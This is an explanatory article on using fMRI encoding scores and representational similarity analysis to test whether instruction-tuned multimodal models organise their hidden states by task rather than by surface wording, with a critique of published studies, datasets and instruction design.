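# Using fMRI encoding scores to test whether instruction-tuned multimodal models organise their representations by task

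## What the test measures and why it was proposed

An fMRI encoding score measures how well the internal states of an AI model predict the brain activity of people who saw or heard the same material. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records brain activity through its effect on the blood. Neuroscientists have long used such predictions to learn what information different parts of the brain represent, and others have used the same method to interpret AI models. Since 2025, some researchers have given one model several instructions about the same image or film, computed scores for each instruction, and compared which parts of the brain the model's internal states predict best under each. Some of them read the differences as evidence that the model organises its internal states by task rather than by the look of the material or the wording of the instruction.

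A researcher might give a model the same short film clip of three people arguing around a table twice, once with the instruction "How many people are in the video?" and once with "What emotions do the characters express?" Both are shortened from a set of 13 instructions that Oota, Pahwa and colleagues (2025) gave to several video models in *Instruction-Tuned Video-Audio Models Elucidate Functional Specialization in the Brain*. The people in the scanner only watched the film, without either question, so the researcher compares both sets of the model's internal states with the same brain recording.

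### The model and its hidden states

An instruction-tuned multimodal model takes images, video or audio together with text. After the main training, its developers train it further to follow written instructions for many kinds of task, which is why a single model can count people, write a caption or describe a mood. The model before instruction tuning is the base checkpoint. In their film study, Oota, Pahwa and colleagues call it the "ICL" model, short for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt alone.

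Such a model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. It processes the input through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer below. At every layer the model holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, called the hidden state. *Correlating instruction-tuning (in multimodal models) with vision-language processing (in the brain)* (Oota, Jindal and colleagues, 2025) examined three models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. The individual numbers have no labels, so nobody can tell by reading them whether the model is counting people or judging their mood.

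To keep the data manageable, both 2025 studies average the hidden states over the tokens of the model's answer. For the clip of the argument, this gives two vectors per layer, one from the counting question and one from the emotion question. Repeating this for the whole film gives two series of vectors, which the researcher can align in time with the brain recording.

### From hidden states to brain activity

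Active neurons change the oxygen level of the blood around them, and fMRI detects the change. *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing* (Toneva and Wehbe, 2019) gives its resolution as two to three millimetres in space and several seconds in time, with a response that peaks about six seconds after the event that caused it. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, small volumes of tissue that each yield one signal over time, and a typical recording has around 100,000 of them. In the film study, four people watched feature films while the scanner took one image of the brain every 1.49 seconds. Neuroscientists call this passive viewing because the participants had no task to perform.

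*The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) defines an encoding model as a description of how features of a stimulus or task predict activity in some part of the brain. Here the features are the hidden states. For each voxel, the researcher fits a linear regression that assigns a weight to each number in the hidden-state vector, with some allowance for the slow blood response. The researcher then uses these weights to predict the voxel's signal in held-out data. The encoding score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded signals.

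No model could reach a correlation of 1, because the recording contains noise unrelated to the film. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach on that voxel, and divide the encoding score by it. The result is the normalised score, which the papers call "normalised brain alignment".

Each voxel now has a score for the counting question and another for the emotion question. If the emotion vectors predict the voxel's activity better, the researcher assigns it to the emotion instruction. Doing this for every voxel produces a map of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, with one colour per instruction. Maps of this kind, with 13 colours, are central to the film study.

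According to Dupré la Tour and colleagues, a good score shows that some of the information in the features is also present in that part of the brain. It does not show which information, and there are many candidates because each vector contains thousands of unlabelled numbers.

### Two rival hypotheses

One hypothesis is that the model's hidden states have task structure, meaning that they are organised by what the instruction requires the model to work out. If so, the vectors for a question about counting people and a question about reading emotions differ because the two questions set different tasks.

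The rival hypothesis is that the representations follow surface content, meaning the wording of the instruction, what is visible or audible in the clip, and the wording and length of the answer. The counting question tends to produce a short answer containing a number, while the emotion question produces a longer one with words such as "angry" and "tense". Those differences alone would separate the two sets of vectors, even in a model that does not organise its representations by task.

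Both hypotheses predict a difference between the two questions, so finding one does not show which hypothesis is right. Their predictions differ for instructions that share a task but not wording, or wording but not a task. "Give the size of the group on screen" shares almost no words with "How many people are in the video?" but sets the same task, so under task structure the two should produce similar hidden states. "How many people in the video are upset?" repeats most of the counting question but also requires the model to judge emotions. If surface content dominates, the hidden states it produces should still be close to those of the plain counting question. A model will presumably show some of both patterns, in proportions that may change from layer to layer.

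If instruction tuning produces task structure, the tuned model should depend less on the wording of the instructions than the base checkpoint, which is the same network before tuning. Oota and colleagues checked this in the film study with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares two systems by correlating their tables of pairwise similarities between the same items. They report that the base checkpoint's hidden states tracked the wording far more closely than the tuned model's.

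### Where the idea came from

Toneva and Wehbe proposed using brain recordings to interpret language models. Researchers usually find out what a hidden state contains by testing it on small, well-defined problems such as identifying parts of speech, but high-level meaning is hard to turn into such a problem. The brain processes this kind of meaning in regions whose functions neuroscientists partly know, so Toneva and Wehbe used the layers of four language models to predict the activity recorded in each region while people read a chapter of a Harry Potter novel.

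In the same year, *Neural Taskonomy*, by Wang, Tarr and Wehbe, brought tasks into the comparison. They took 21 vision networks, each trained on a single task such as estimating depth or classifying scenes, and mapped the brain areas whose activity each network predicted. They used the networks to draw conclusions about the brain, the reverse of the inference at issue here. A referee objected, in a report on the paper's 2019 NeurIPS review page, that the results supported conclusions only about the networks, unless the networks explained all the activity that any model could explain. Wang and colleagues themselves called it premature to claim new functional areas in the brain without experiments that manipulate the tasks in question.

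Separate networks are also hard to compare precisely, because each has its own training and weights. Instruction tuning removed that difficulty. In their 2025 image study, Oota and colleagues obtained ten sets of hidden states from each model by changing only the instruction that accompanied a photograph. They describe their work as the first to use instruction-tuned multimodal models in this way. The film study extended the procedure to video and audio.

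Two more instruction studies followed. *How does longer temporal context enhance multimodal narrative video processing* (Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) used four instructions about story and character, and suggested that instructions can serve as probes of the representations a model shares with the brain. *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 32 people playing Atari-style video games instead of recordings of passive viewing. Subba Reddy Oota is the first author of all four instruction studies, and several co-authors recur, so agreement among the studies is weaker evidence than agreement among independent laboratories would be.

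### The inference, step by step

Toneva and Wehbe state their reasoning openly. If a layer predicts activity in a brain region, the layer shares information with that region, and existing knowledge about the region then says something about the layer. The instruction studies add a comparison between tasks. Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. For one and the same clip, different instructions produce different hidden states.
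2. These hidden states predict different brain regions. Those from the emotion question score best in some voxels, those from the counting question in others.
3. The regions that an instruction predicts best serve the function that the instruction calls for.
4. Therefore the model organises its hidden states by task.

Each later step of the method tests one of these links.

Instructions almost certainly change the hidden states, because the two questions put different text into the model and the vectors are averages over different answers. The researcher needs to establish whether the hidden states change with the task or only with the words. RSA is the most direct way to check this, and the answer depends on which instructions the researcher chooses and which tokens the vectors come from.

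Whether the hidden states from different instructions predict different brain regions depends on the recordings, on how the encoding model is fitted, and above all on how large the differences between instructions are. A map that shows only the best-predicting instruction gives a voxel the same colour whether the margin is wide or negligible. Variance partitioning is more informative because it splits the variance explained by two sets of features into a shared part and a part unique to each. In the image study, Oota and colleagues found that most of the variance was shared across instructions, so the argument for organisation by task rests on a fairly small remainder.

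The match between regions and functions comes from earlier research on what each region does. Toneva and Wehbe warn against reverse inference, which means inferring a mental process from activity in a region. Suppose that counting objects activates a region that another experiment found active during silent speech. This does not show that people speak silently while they count, because a region can take part in more than one process. Toneva and Wehbe therefore interpret a match only if the region's function is well studied in a task similar to theirs, or if they can show within the same experiment that the layer and a specific process explain overlapping parts of the activity.

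In the middle frontal gyrus, a strip of the frontal lobe, the emotion instruction had the largest share of voxels in the film study, at 26.4 per cent, followed by the instruction about how many people there are and what they are doing, at 20.1 per cent. Oota and colleagues call this pattern consistent with the region's role in higher-order reasoning, emotional integration and cognitive control. That description is so broad that it would have fitted the opposite order equally well. Recordings of people performing several different tasks could narrow the interpretation, because they would show directly which regions respond to which demand.

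The final step, from matching regions to a model that organises its states by task, does not follow from the three premises. Answers about emotion contain words about faces, voices and quarrels, and these words change with the scenes in the film. Vectors averaged over such answers might predict regions that respond to social scenes because the answers describe those scenes in more detail. Better scores cannot rule this out, because they show only that the hidden states contain information, which the model may never use for the task. An intervention can go further, because the researcher changes the hidden states directly and observes the effect on the model's behaviour. If changing the part of the hidden state that predicts the supposed emotion regions alters the model's answers about emotion but not its counting, the case for task structure becomes much stronger. Such tests are scarce in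 the wider field too. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) notes that claims about how brain-like a model is usually rest on correlations, and that researchers rarely put them to rigorous causal tests.

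## Choosing brain recordings: passive viewing or several tasks

An encoding model needs hours of recording from each person, so researchers have run the instruction test on large public datasets instead of scanning people themselves. Oota and colleagues used the Natural Scenes Dataset for their image study and Movie10, a set of recordings from the Courtois NeuroMod project in Montreal, for their film study. Within each dataset, participants had a single task throughout, which limits what a comparison between instructions can show.

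### The two datasets

The Natural Scenes Dataset, which Emily Allen and colleagues published in 2022, contains recordings of eight people looking at photographs of everyday scenes. Each person was meant to see 10,000 photographs three times each, over up to 40 sessions, but some did not finish. A thousand of the photographs were the same for everyone. The image study used the four people who completed every session. Oota and colleagues averaged each person's three responses to each photograph, fitted the encoding models on the 9,000 photographs that only that person saw, and tested them on the 1,000 shared ones.

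The participants had a memory task, although Oota and colleagues describe the recordings as passive viewing. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* reports that participants had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen during the three seconds that each photograph was visible. They also had to answer "Have you seen this image before?", according to *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*. The right answer is "no" at the first showing and "yes" at the next two, so an average over all three mixes responses to new and familiar pictures. *Re-expression of CA1 and entorhinal activity patterns preserves temporal context memory* uses the same recordings to study memory. None of the ten instructions in the image study gives the model a comparable task.

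The effect of the memory task on the encoding scores is hard to estimate. It may be small, because the image study kept only the voxels at the back of the brain that respond most to the photographs, 13,000 to 16,000 per person. But this selection leaves out the frontal lobe, where several of the experiments described below found strong effects of task.

Movie10 comes closer to ordinary viewing. The participants watched and heard *The Bourne Supremacy*, *The Wolf of Wall Street*, *Hidden Figures* and *Life*, the last two twice. Oota and colleagues tested the encoding models on *Life* and averaged its two viewings to reduce noise. The recordings of two other participants are not public.

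The training set has 11,017 time points, or about 274 minutes. That is almost exactly the combined length of *The Bourne Supremacy* and *The Wolf of Wall Street*, so *Hidden Figures* seems to have gone unused. The test set has 2,013 time points and covers the 50 minutes of *Life*, a BBC nature documentary. This is an odd choice for instructions about the characters' emotions or the central conflict of the story, because the weights are fitted to responses to a spy thriller and a film about stockbrokers, then tested on responses to footage of animals. Participants also watched *Hidden Figures* twice, so a second test on a film with human characters would need no new scanning.

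### Why a fixed task limits the comparison

Oota and colleagues recommend using instructions to vary task goals while the stimulus stays the same, but the instructions vary only the model's goals, not the viewers'.

Let *s* stand for a film clip, *t* for the instruction to the model, and *v* for whatever the viewer is trying to do. The hidden states are then a function h(*s*, *t*), and a voxel's signal is a function b(*s*, *v*). In Movie10, *v* has only one value, free viewing, and the researcher fits the hidden states from all 13 instructions to the same b(*s*, free viewing). If the emotion question gets a better score than the counting question, then h(*s*, emotion) resembles free viewing more closely than h(*s*, counting) does. To find out whether model and brain change alike, the researcher would need to compare two differences:

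- in the model, h(*s*, emotion) − h(*s*, counting)
- in the brain, b(*s*, emotion) − b(*s*, counting)

Movie10 cannot supply the second difference.

In *Modeling Task Effects on Meaning Representation in the Brain*, Toneva, Stretcu and colleagues (2020) wrote equations for several ways a task could affect brain activity. The task might have no effect, so that activity depends on the stimulus alone, b = f(*s*). It might add a contribution of its own, b = f(*s*) + g(*v*). Or it might change how the brain processes the stimulus, for example by giving more weight to an object's size when the question is about size. If the task never changes, as in passive viewing, g(*v*) is a constant and disappears when the researcher standardises the signal before fitting. The reweighting is constant too, so all three hypotheses describe activity as a function of the stimulus alone, and passive recordings cannot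 distinguish between them.

A model could therefore follow its instructions perfectly and still score poorly. Suppose the counting question led a model to discard everything about a clip except the number of people. Its hidden states would be strongly organised by task, but they would predict very little of the brain activity of someone just watching the film. Conversely, an instruction that produces a full description of the scene may score well in most regions simply because a free viewer takes in most of the scene. In the film study, the request to describe the video in detail gave the strongest match across the whole brain.

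### How the brain changes with the task

People's brain responses to the same material depend on what they are trying to do. The experiment closest to the instruction studies is in *Attention during natural vision warps semantic representation across the human brain* (Çukur, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2013). Five men watched the same short film clips twice, searching for humans in one condition and for vehicles in the other. They kept their eyes on a central spot and held down a button whenever a target was visible. Each condition lasted 30 minutes.

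Çukur and colleagues labelled the objects and actions in every second of film, using 935 categories, and fitted a separate encoding model for each search task. The weights show a voxel's tuning, meaning which categories it responds to. Tuning shifted significantly in about 60 per cent of cortical voxels, mostly towards the category the person was looking for. The shift was small in the early visual areas, which process edges and motion, and larger in areas further forward. In a few regions, including the temporoparietal junction, tuning shifted away from the target.

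Two controls make this result convincing. Çukur and colleagues standardised each voxel's signal within each condition, so a general rise in activity during one search could not produce the effect. They also repeated the analysis on the parts of the film without humans or vehicles, and the tuning still moved towards the target. During the search for humans, for example, the response to animals and body parts became more like the response to humans. Shahdloo (2022) found similar shifts when people searched for categories of action.

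The share of voxels that change is a poor measure of how much each one changes. In the voxels that the encoding models predicted well, tuning shifts explained about 14 per cent of the variance in the response. This is a substantial effect, but most of the response did not depend on the search.

Nastase, Connolly and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Selectively Reshapes the Geometry of Distributed Semantic Representation*, measured the change with RSA. Twelve people watched two-second clips of five kinds of animal engaged in four kinds of behaviour, such as eating or fighting. They watched for repetitions of the kind of animal in half of the runs and of the behaviour in the other half. Nastase and colleagues compared each brain region's similarity table with an ideal table that groups the clips by behaviour. In three frontal and parietal regions, the average correlation with this ideal table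 was 0.25 when people attended to the animals and 0.33 when they attended to the behaviour. The ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, grouped the clips by animal only when people attended to the animals. Early visual areas showed no such improvement.

A harder task might have a larger effect than these figures show. Participants responded correctly more than 99 per cent of the time, and Nastase and colleagues concede that such an easy task may not have demanded much attention.

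Experiments with still pictures point to much the same regions. Harel, Kravitz and Baker (2014), in *Task Context Impacts Visual Object Processing Differentially Across the Cortex*, had people do six tasks with the same objects. Some tasks concerned physical properties, such as colour, and others conceptual ones, such as whether the object is man-made. Activity in ventral temporal, prefrontal and parietal cortex showed both which task a person was doing and which type it was. Activity in early visual cortex distinguished only the individual physical tasks. Bracci, Daniels and Op de Beeck put their 2017 finding in their title, *Task Context Overrules Object- and Category-Related Representational Content in the Human Parietal Cortex*.

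The evidence is more mixed in higher visual cortex. A 2020 review, *Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain*, concludes that most studies find task has a fairly limited effect there compared with which object people see. It also suggests that task can strongly affect early visual cortex when people shift their attention to another part of the picture. Çukur and colleagues had participants look at a fixed spot, which may be why they found so little change in early visual cortex.

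Some effects are statistically reliable but very small. *Integrative and distinctive coding of visual and conceptual object features* reports on the parahippocampal cortex, which contributes to memory and place recognition. When people answered conceptual questions about objects, the region's similarity table had a rank correlation of 0.046 with a table of conceptual similarity. When they answered visual questions, the correlation was 0.009, which is indistinguishable from zero. Detecting such an effect with a model's hidden states will take a lot of data.

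fMRI is also too slow to show when the task begins to matter. Toneva and colleagues used recordings from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of active neurons every millisecond. Participants saw 60 nouns with line drawings, and for each they answered 20 yes-or-no questions of the type "Is it bigger than a car?" Toneva and colleagues analysed six of the nine participants and always tested their models on questions and nouns that were absent from training.

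The noun affected the signal from about 150 milliseconds after it appeared. The question's main effect came much later, between 475 and 550 milliseconds, in the frontal and left temporal lobes. Participants typically answered at about 900 milliseconds. Toneva and colleagues conclude that the task affects only the end of the processing of a word's meaning, although they add that their data may have been too sparse to reveal earlier effects. Overall, the additive and the reweighting hypotheses predicted the recordings equally well. If the timing is similar for films, an fMRI signal blends an early response that is the same for every task with a later one that varies by task, which would make the task's contribution look smaller.

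In *The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans*, Hebart, Bankson and colleagues (2018) combined MEG with fMRI and also found that task affects object processing late. They describe a sequence of overlapping task-related processes across frontal, parietal, occipital and temporal cortex.

None of these experiments compares a task with free viewing, the comparison that matters most for Movie10. *Visual-Semantic Tuning across the Cortex Shifts between Tasks* (Zhang and Gallant, 2026) comes closest. It compared five people who watched film clips with six others who drove a car through a virtual city. Tuning to 11 shared categories, such as people, vehicles and buildings, differed significantly in 42 per cent of the cortex. It differed most in three regions that respond to places, followed by two that direct visual attention. The smallest differences were in the primary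 visual cortex and in regions that respond to faces, bodies and other people's beliefs.

Zhang and Gallant call the study exploratory because the two groups differed in much more than their task. They found that differences in how often the categories appeared in the films and in the city explained no more of the shifts than expected by chance. But the drivers also moved their hands, chose their own route and looked wherever they liked, while the film viewers kept their eyes on a fixed point.

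### What passive recordings can still show

The best argument for passive recordings is that people who follow a film keep track of who is present, where the scene takes place and what has just happened, without anyone asking them to. They would therefore be performing many of the tasks in the instruction set at once, and different brain regions may specialise in different tasks. The film study uses this idea when it links its narrative instructions to earlier work by Christopher Baldassano and colleagues on how the brain divides a continuous story into events.

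*A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this argument. It describes TRIBE v2, a network trained to predict fMRI activity from video, sound and text. The training data came from 25 people who watched videos or listened to stories, and included recordings from Courtois NeuroMod. In simulations of classic laboratory experiments, the network correctly predicted which regions respond more to faces, places, bodies or written characters, and located the areas that process language. Recordings of people who simply watch and listen therefore contain a good deal of information about specialised regions.

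However, all of these simulated experiments compare different stimuli, such as faces and places. TRIBE v2 receives only the stimulus as input, so it has to predict the same activity for two people who watch the same clip with different goals. d'Ascoli and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation and write that the model treats the brain as "a passive observer of naturalistic stimuli".

The defence also has the weakness that nobody knows what a free viewer attends to at a given moment, and more data of the same kind would not fix this. Nastase and colleagues left out a condition without a task because people's spontaneous attention to meaningful films is so hard to control. Eye tracking offers a partial remedy. In the driving experiment, Zhang and Gallant described the scene only within a small circle around where the driver was looking, and a researcher could crop the model's video input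 in a similar way.

Passive recordings probably suit some instructions better than others. The regions that respond to faces and bodies changed little between watching and driving, so their activity during passive viewing may be similar to their activity when a viewer has been asked about the people on screen. The regions that respond to places changed the most, so Movie10 is a weaker test of an instruction such as "Where is this video taken from?"

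### Recordings with several tasks

Some datasets cover a very wide range of tasks. For *Quantitative Models Reveal the Organization of Diverse Cognitive Functions in the Brain*, Nakai and Nishimoto (2020) recorded people performing 103 tasks. The Multi-Domain Task Battery takes the same approach with fewer tasks. Individual Brain Charting, which supplied the experiments that d'Ascoli and colleagues simulated, contains recordings of the same group of people doing many classic experiments. A researcher could give a multimodal model each task's material and instructions, fit the encoding model on some tasks, and test whether it predicts brain activity during the others.

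In fMRI collections that cover several tasks, each task usually has its own stimuli. Participants see sums in a calculation task and faces in a face task, so a difference in brain activity may be due to the stimuli instead of the task. Giving the model the right stimuli with the wrong instruction would help to separate the two, because if the encoding score does not fall, the instruction contributed nothing to it.

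Even among newer datasets, a large public recording of people watching the same film under several instructions does not yet seem to exist. *CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience* describes up to 36 sessions per person in which four Courtois NeuroMod participants tried to recognise photographs they had seen before. Three of the four are also in the film study, so the same people were recorded during free viewing and during a memory task, but the free viewing used films and the memory task used photographs.

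Smaller experiments show how recordings with several tasks could be designed. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* varies the task for both simulated networks and people. The trained networks predicted how the brain should keep the tasks apart, and fMRI recordings matched this prediction in prefrontal, cingulate and parietal cortex. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* separates a task from the attention it requires. Its 13 participants always attended to the shapes of objects, but they looked for exact repetitions in one task and for an object from the wrong category in the other. A similar control would be useful when varying instructions, because asking viewers about emotions also directs their eyes to faces.

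For instruction-tuned models, the most informative design crosses the model's instructions with the viewers' tasks. Suppose that people watch the same clips twice, once to judge emotions and once to count, and that the model receives both questions. Using the hidden states from each question to predict each set of recordings gives four encoding scores. If the emotion question merely produces richer hidden states, those states will predict both sets of recordings better. If the model and the brain change with the task in similar ways, the emotion states will better predict the recordings from the emotion task and the counting states will better predict those from the counting task, a pattern that a generally better set of features cannot produce.

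Such a recording is feasible. Repeating the film study's 274 minutes of training data for all 13 instructions would take almost 60 hours per person, but Çukur and colleagues found clear shifts with 30 minutes per task, which would bring the total down to six and a half hours. Hidden states have more dimensions than a list of 935 categories, so the time needed is probably between these two figures. The order of the tasks should differ between viewers, because a clip is no longer new the second time, and a free-viewing condition would allow comparison with Movie10.

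The recordings that already exist suit different questions:

| Recording | Material and task | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Scenes Dataset | Thousands of photographs, one memory task | Which instruction's hidden states best predict visual cortex while people try to recognise pictures? | Any effect of a change of task; sound and plot |
| Movie10 | Four films with sound, free viewing | Which instruction's hidden states most resemble ordinary film viewing? | Whether model and brain change alike |
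| Çukur and colleagues | The same film clips, two search tasks | Does telling a model to look for people or vehicles change it as the search changes the brain? | Abstract tasks such as judging emotions |
| Nastase and colleagues | The same animal clips, attention to animal or behaviour | Do the similarity tables of model and brain change in the same direction? | Longer events; free viewing |
| Toneva and colleagues | The same 60 nouns, 20 questions, MEG | Can a model predict the effect of a question it was not fitted on, and when does that effect begin? | Films; precise location in the brain |
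| Nakai and Nishimoto; Multi-Domain Task Battery; Individual Brain Charting | Many tasks, mostly with their own material | Do hidden states predict brain activity across a wide range of tasks? | Whether the task or the material causes a difference |
| Movie10 with CNeuroMod-THINGS | Films viewed freely and photographs in a memory task, three people in both | Does an encoding model fitted under one task still work in the same brain under another? | Whether the task or the material causes a difference |

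## Choosing instructions and extracting the model's representations

After choosing a recording, the researcher decides what to ask the model about each picture or clip and which of its hidden states to compare with the brain. Either decision can make results differ between instructions for reasons unrelated to the task.

### The published instructions

For the image study, Oota and colleagues drew on MultiInstruct, a collection of 62 multimodal tasks, and picked tasks that apply to any photograph. For the film study, they drew on VideoInstruct100K, a training set for video models. The table shows all ten image instructions and seven of the 13 film instructions. An ellipsis marks an omitted follow-up question.

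| Material | Instruction | Label in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | "What type of environment is shown in the image?" | Commonsense reasoning |
| Photographs | "How many animals are there in the image?" | Image understanding |
| Photographs | "List any food items visible." | Image understanding |
| Photographs | "Describe the most dominant color in the image" | Image understanding |
| Photographs | "What is the foreground of the image? What is in the background?" | Visual question answering |
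| Photographs | "Are there any people in this image? If yes, describe them." | Visual question answering |
| Photographs | "What is in this image?" | Visual question answering |
| Photographs | "Highlight the area that shows a natural outdoor scene." | Scene recognition |
| Photographs | "What kind of interaction is happening between the animate and inanimate objects here?" | Visual relationship |
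| Photographs | "Generate some text to describe the image" | Image captioning |
| Films | "Explain how an early event in the video influences later developments." | Linking events |
| Films | "What emotions do the characters express during the video? …" | Emotion and sentiment analysis |
| Films | "Where is this video taken from? …" | Spatial understanding |
| Films | "Can you describe the video content in detail?" | Video understanding |
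| Films | "Summarize the main storyline of the movie. …" | Narrative understanding |
| Films | "Caption the video in a short sentence." | Video captioning |
| Films | "How many people are in the video, and what are they doing?" | Visual question answering |

The labels are only a rough guide to the tasks. The question about the type of environment is labelled commonsense reasoning, although it requires little more than classifying the scene. A model that outputs only text cannot carry out the instruction to highlight an area. When Oota and colleagues regrouped the image instructions by visual concept, they placed the request to list food under counting, and the question about people under both counting and recognition. Several instructions also combine two tasks, such as counting people and saying what they are doing.

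A more serious problem is that each task has only one wording. "How many animals are there in the image?" and "List any food items visible" differ in task, but also in topic, words and type of answer, and any of these could explain a difference in the voxels their representations predict. Adding more tasks with one wording each would not help, because the new tasks would also differ in words and topic.

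The two requests for a short caption and a detailed description of a film come closest to a controlled pair, because they set much the same task and differ mainly in how much the model should write. If the representations they produce predict different voxels, the length and detail of the answer are the most likely cause.

### A crossed set of instructions

A crossed set combines every task with every wording, so that the two no longer vary together. It is worth crossing the topic as well, meaning the things in the scene that the instruction is about. Two tasks, two topics and two wordings give eight instructions:

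| Task and topic | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Count people | "Look at the people in this picture and say how many there are." | "Give the size of the human group in view." |
| 2. Judge people's emotion | "Look at the people in this picture and say how they feel." | "Give the mood of the human group in view." |
| 3. Count animals | "Look at the animals in this picture and say how many there are." | "Give the size of the animal group in view." |
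| 4. Judge animals' emotion | "Look at the animals in this picture and say how they feel." | "Give the mood of the animal group in view." |

In wording B, changing the task changes only one word. Instructions for the same task share almost no words across the two wordings. The eight instructions form 28 pairs, four for each row of the next table. Each row gives an example pair and states whether its two sets of hidden states should be similar if the model organises them by task, instruction wording, topic, or answer text.

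| Example | What the two instructions share | By task | By wording | By topic | By answer text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A and 1B | Task and topic | Similar | Different | Similar | Similar |
| 1A and 2A | Topic and wording | Different | Similar | Similar | Different |
| 1A and 3A | Task and wording | Similar | Similar | Different | Fairly similar |
| 1A and 3B | Task | Similar | Different | Different | Fairly similar |
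| 1A and 4A | Wording | Different | Similar | Different | Different |
| 1A and 2B | Topic | Different | Different | Similar | Different |
| 1A and 4B | Nothing | Different | Different | Different | Different |

Pairs such as 1A and 3B are the most informative, because the instructions share a task but neither a topic nor a wording. Hidden states for the same picture will resemble each other to some extent whatever the instructions are, so the researcher needs a baseline. Pairs with nothing in common provide one:

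- task effect = mean similarity of pairs that share only the task − mean similarity of pairs that share nothing
- wording effect = mean similarity of pairs that share only the wording − mean similarity of pairs that share nothing

The topic effect has the same form. The task effect should be the largest of the three if the model organises its representations by task, whereas the wording or topic effect should be larger if surface content dominates.

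The set also helps in interpreting encoding scores. If the model organises its representations by task, 1A and 1B should predict the same voxels about equally well, and nearly all the variance they explain should be shared. Any variance unique to one paraphrase measures how much a change of wording alone can produce. A researcher can then judge whether the unique variance of two different tasks is larger.

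The pictures must contain both people and animals, or many answers will be "none". The Natural Scenes Dataset is suitable because its photographs have category labels that include both. Movie10 is less suitable because its test film is a nature documentary.

The last column of the table shows that the crossed set cannot separate task from answer text. Two instructions that set the same task tend to produce the same kind of answer, so task and answer text predict nearly the same pattern. Only the extraction step can separate them.

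### The paraphrase check

In their 2026 study of longer film clips, Oota and colleagues tested whether the wording of their four prompts mattered. Three prompts asked what motivates a character, whether the moment marks a boundary between events, and how it connects to the wider story, and the fourth asked for a summary. They reworded each prompt without changing its meaning, wrote one generic prompt, and computed the cosine similarity between the resulting vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

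Original prompts had similarities above 0.93 with paraphrased prompts and between 0.67 and 0.75 with generic prompts. Oota and colleagues conclude that their brain results reflect "genuine task-conditioning rather than surface text effects".

The figures count against the simplest wording explanation, in which the exact words of the prompt determine the hidden states. But a paraphrase keeps the topic as well as the task. The original motivation prompt asks about the character's likely motivation or emotional state, and its paraphrase asks what the character is feeling or trying to achieve. A model that attended more to the characters without inferring any motive would produce similar hidden states for both. The paraphrase should also lead to a similar answer, and therefore a similar vector.

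The generic prompt is not a neutral comparison either. It asks for a summary, the character's motivation, the link to the wider story and a judgement about the event boundary, although Oota and colleagues describe it as stripped of task-specific content. The lower similarities therefore come from comparing one task with all four at once, and probably a shorter answer with a longer one. Comparing the task prompts with each other, such as motivation with event boundary, would have been more useful, but the check does not include this. If those similarities were also above 0.9, the high values for paraphrases would mean little.

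Cosine similarity also picks up differences that do not affect the encoding score. Suppose a prompt adds the same vector to the hidden states of every clip. This lowers the prompt's similarity to other prompts but does not change its encoding score, because standardising each feature before fitting removes anything constant across clips. The drop to about 0.7 could come largely from such shifts, which could not make two prompts predict different brain regions. Subtracting each prompt's average vector before computing the similarities would remove them.

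### From the answer to a vector

Extraction starts with the model's answer, which consists of *n* tokens. Each token can depend only on the tokens before it, so the hidden state of the third answer token reflects the picture, the instruction and the first two answer tokens. In the image study, Oota and colleagues say they let the model write an answer first because the hidden states then depend on both the input and the generated text.

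If *h*(*l*, *i*) is the hidden state of answer token *i* at layer *l*, the vector for that layer is the average over the answer:

*v*(*l*) = [*h*(*l*, 1) + *h*(*l*, 2) + … + *h*(*l*, *n*)] / *n*

The average gives every token the same weight, so "the" counts as much as "angry". It also varies less for longer answers. If the tokens' hidden states varied independently, the spread of the average would shrink with the square root of the number of tokens, and the average for a 64-token answer would vary only an eighth as much as for a one-token answer. Tokens in a sentence are not independent, so the real effect is smaller, but the vector for a paragraph still changes more gradually from clip to clip than the vector for a one-word answer, which changes abruptly whenever the word does.

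The next choice is which layer to use. Before the first layer, a token's vector depends only on the token itself, not on the picture or instruction, so the average reflects only which words the answer contains. Deeper layers add information from the context. The image study's maps show 33 layers for models that have 32, presumably because they include this input level. The input level can serve as a control, because if differences between instructions already appear there, the choice of words is enough to explain them.

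The best layer varies between models. In the image study, the higher visual regions matched the middle layers of InstructBLIP and IDEFICS but the later layers of mPLUG-Owl. Picking the best layer separately for each instruction may mean comparing instructions at different depths, and it gives each instruction many chances to score well by luck. It is safer to use the same layer for all instructions and to choose it without looking at the test data.

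Finally, the image study uses principal component analysis to reduce each vector from 4,096 numbers to 1,024, keeping the directions in which the vectors vary most. The researcher should compute these directions from the training pictures alone and use the same ones for every instruction. If each instruction had its own directions, the vectors for different instructions would not be directly comparable. The reduction can also remove a difference that matters for the task if that difference is small.

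Researchers can also extract representations from the input instead of averaging over a generated answer. Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing*, used recordings of people who saw 180 words, such as "bird", each with six pictures or in six sentences. They gave the models the same material and, for the models that process text and context together, took the hidden states at the word. The models generated no answer, so the choice and number of answer words could not influence the result.

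### What the answers contain

Oota and colleagues published sample answers from six video models to all 13 film instructions for a clip from *The Wolf of Wall Street* in which two men talk in a bar. When asked where the video was taken, InstructBLIPVideo answered "Restaurant". When asked for a detailed description, it wrote a paragraph about the two men, their drinks, the bottles behind them, the other guests and the dim lighting. The vector for the first answer is an average over one word, while the vector for the second is an average over dozens, most of which name visible things. Their encoding scores could therefore differ for reasons unrelated to spatial understanding.

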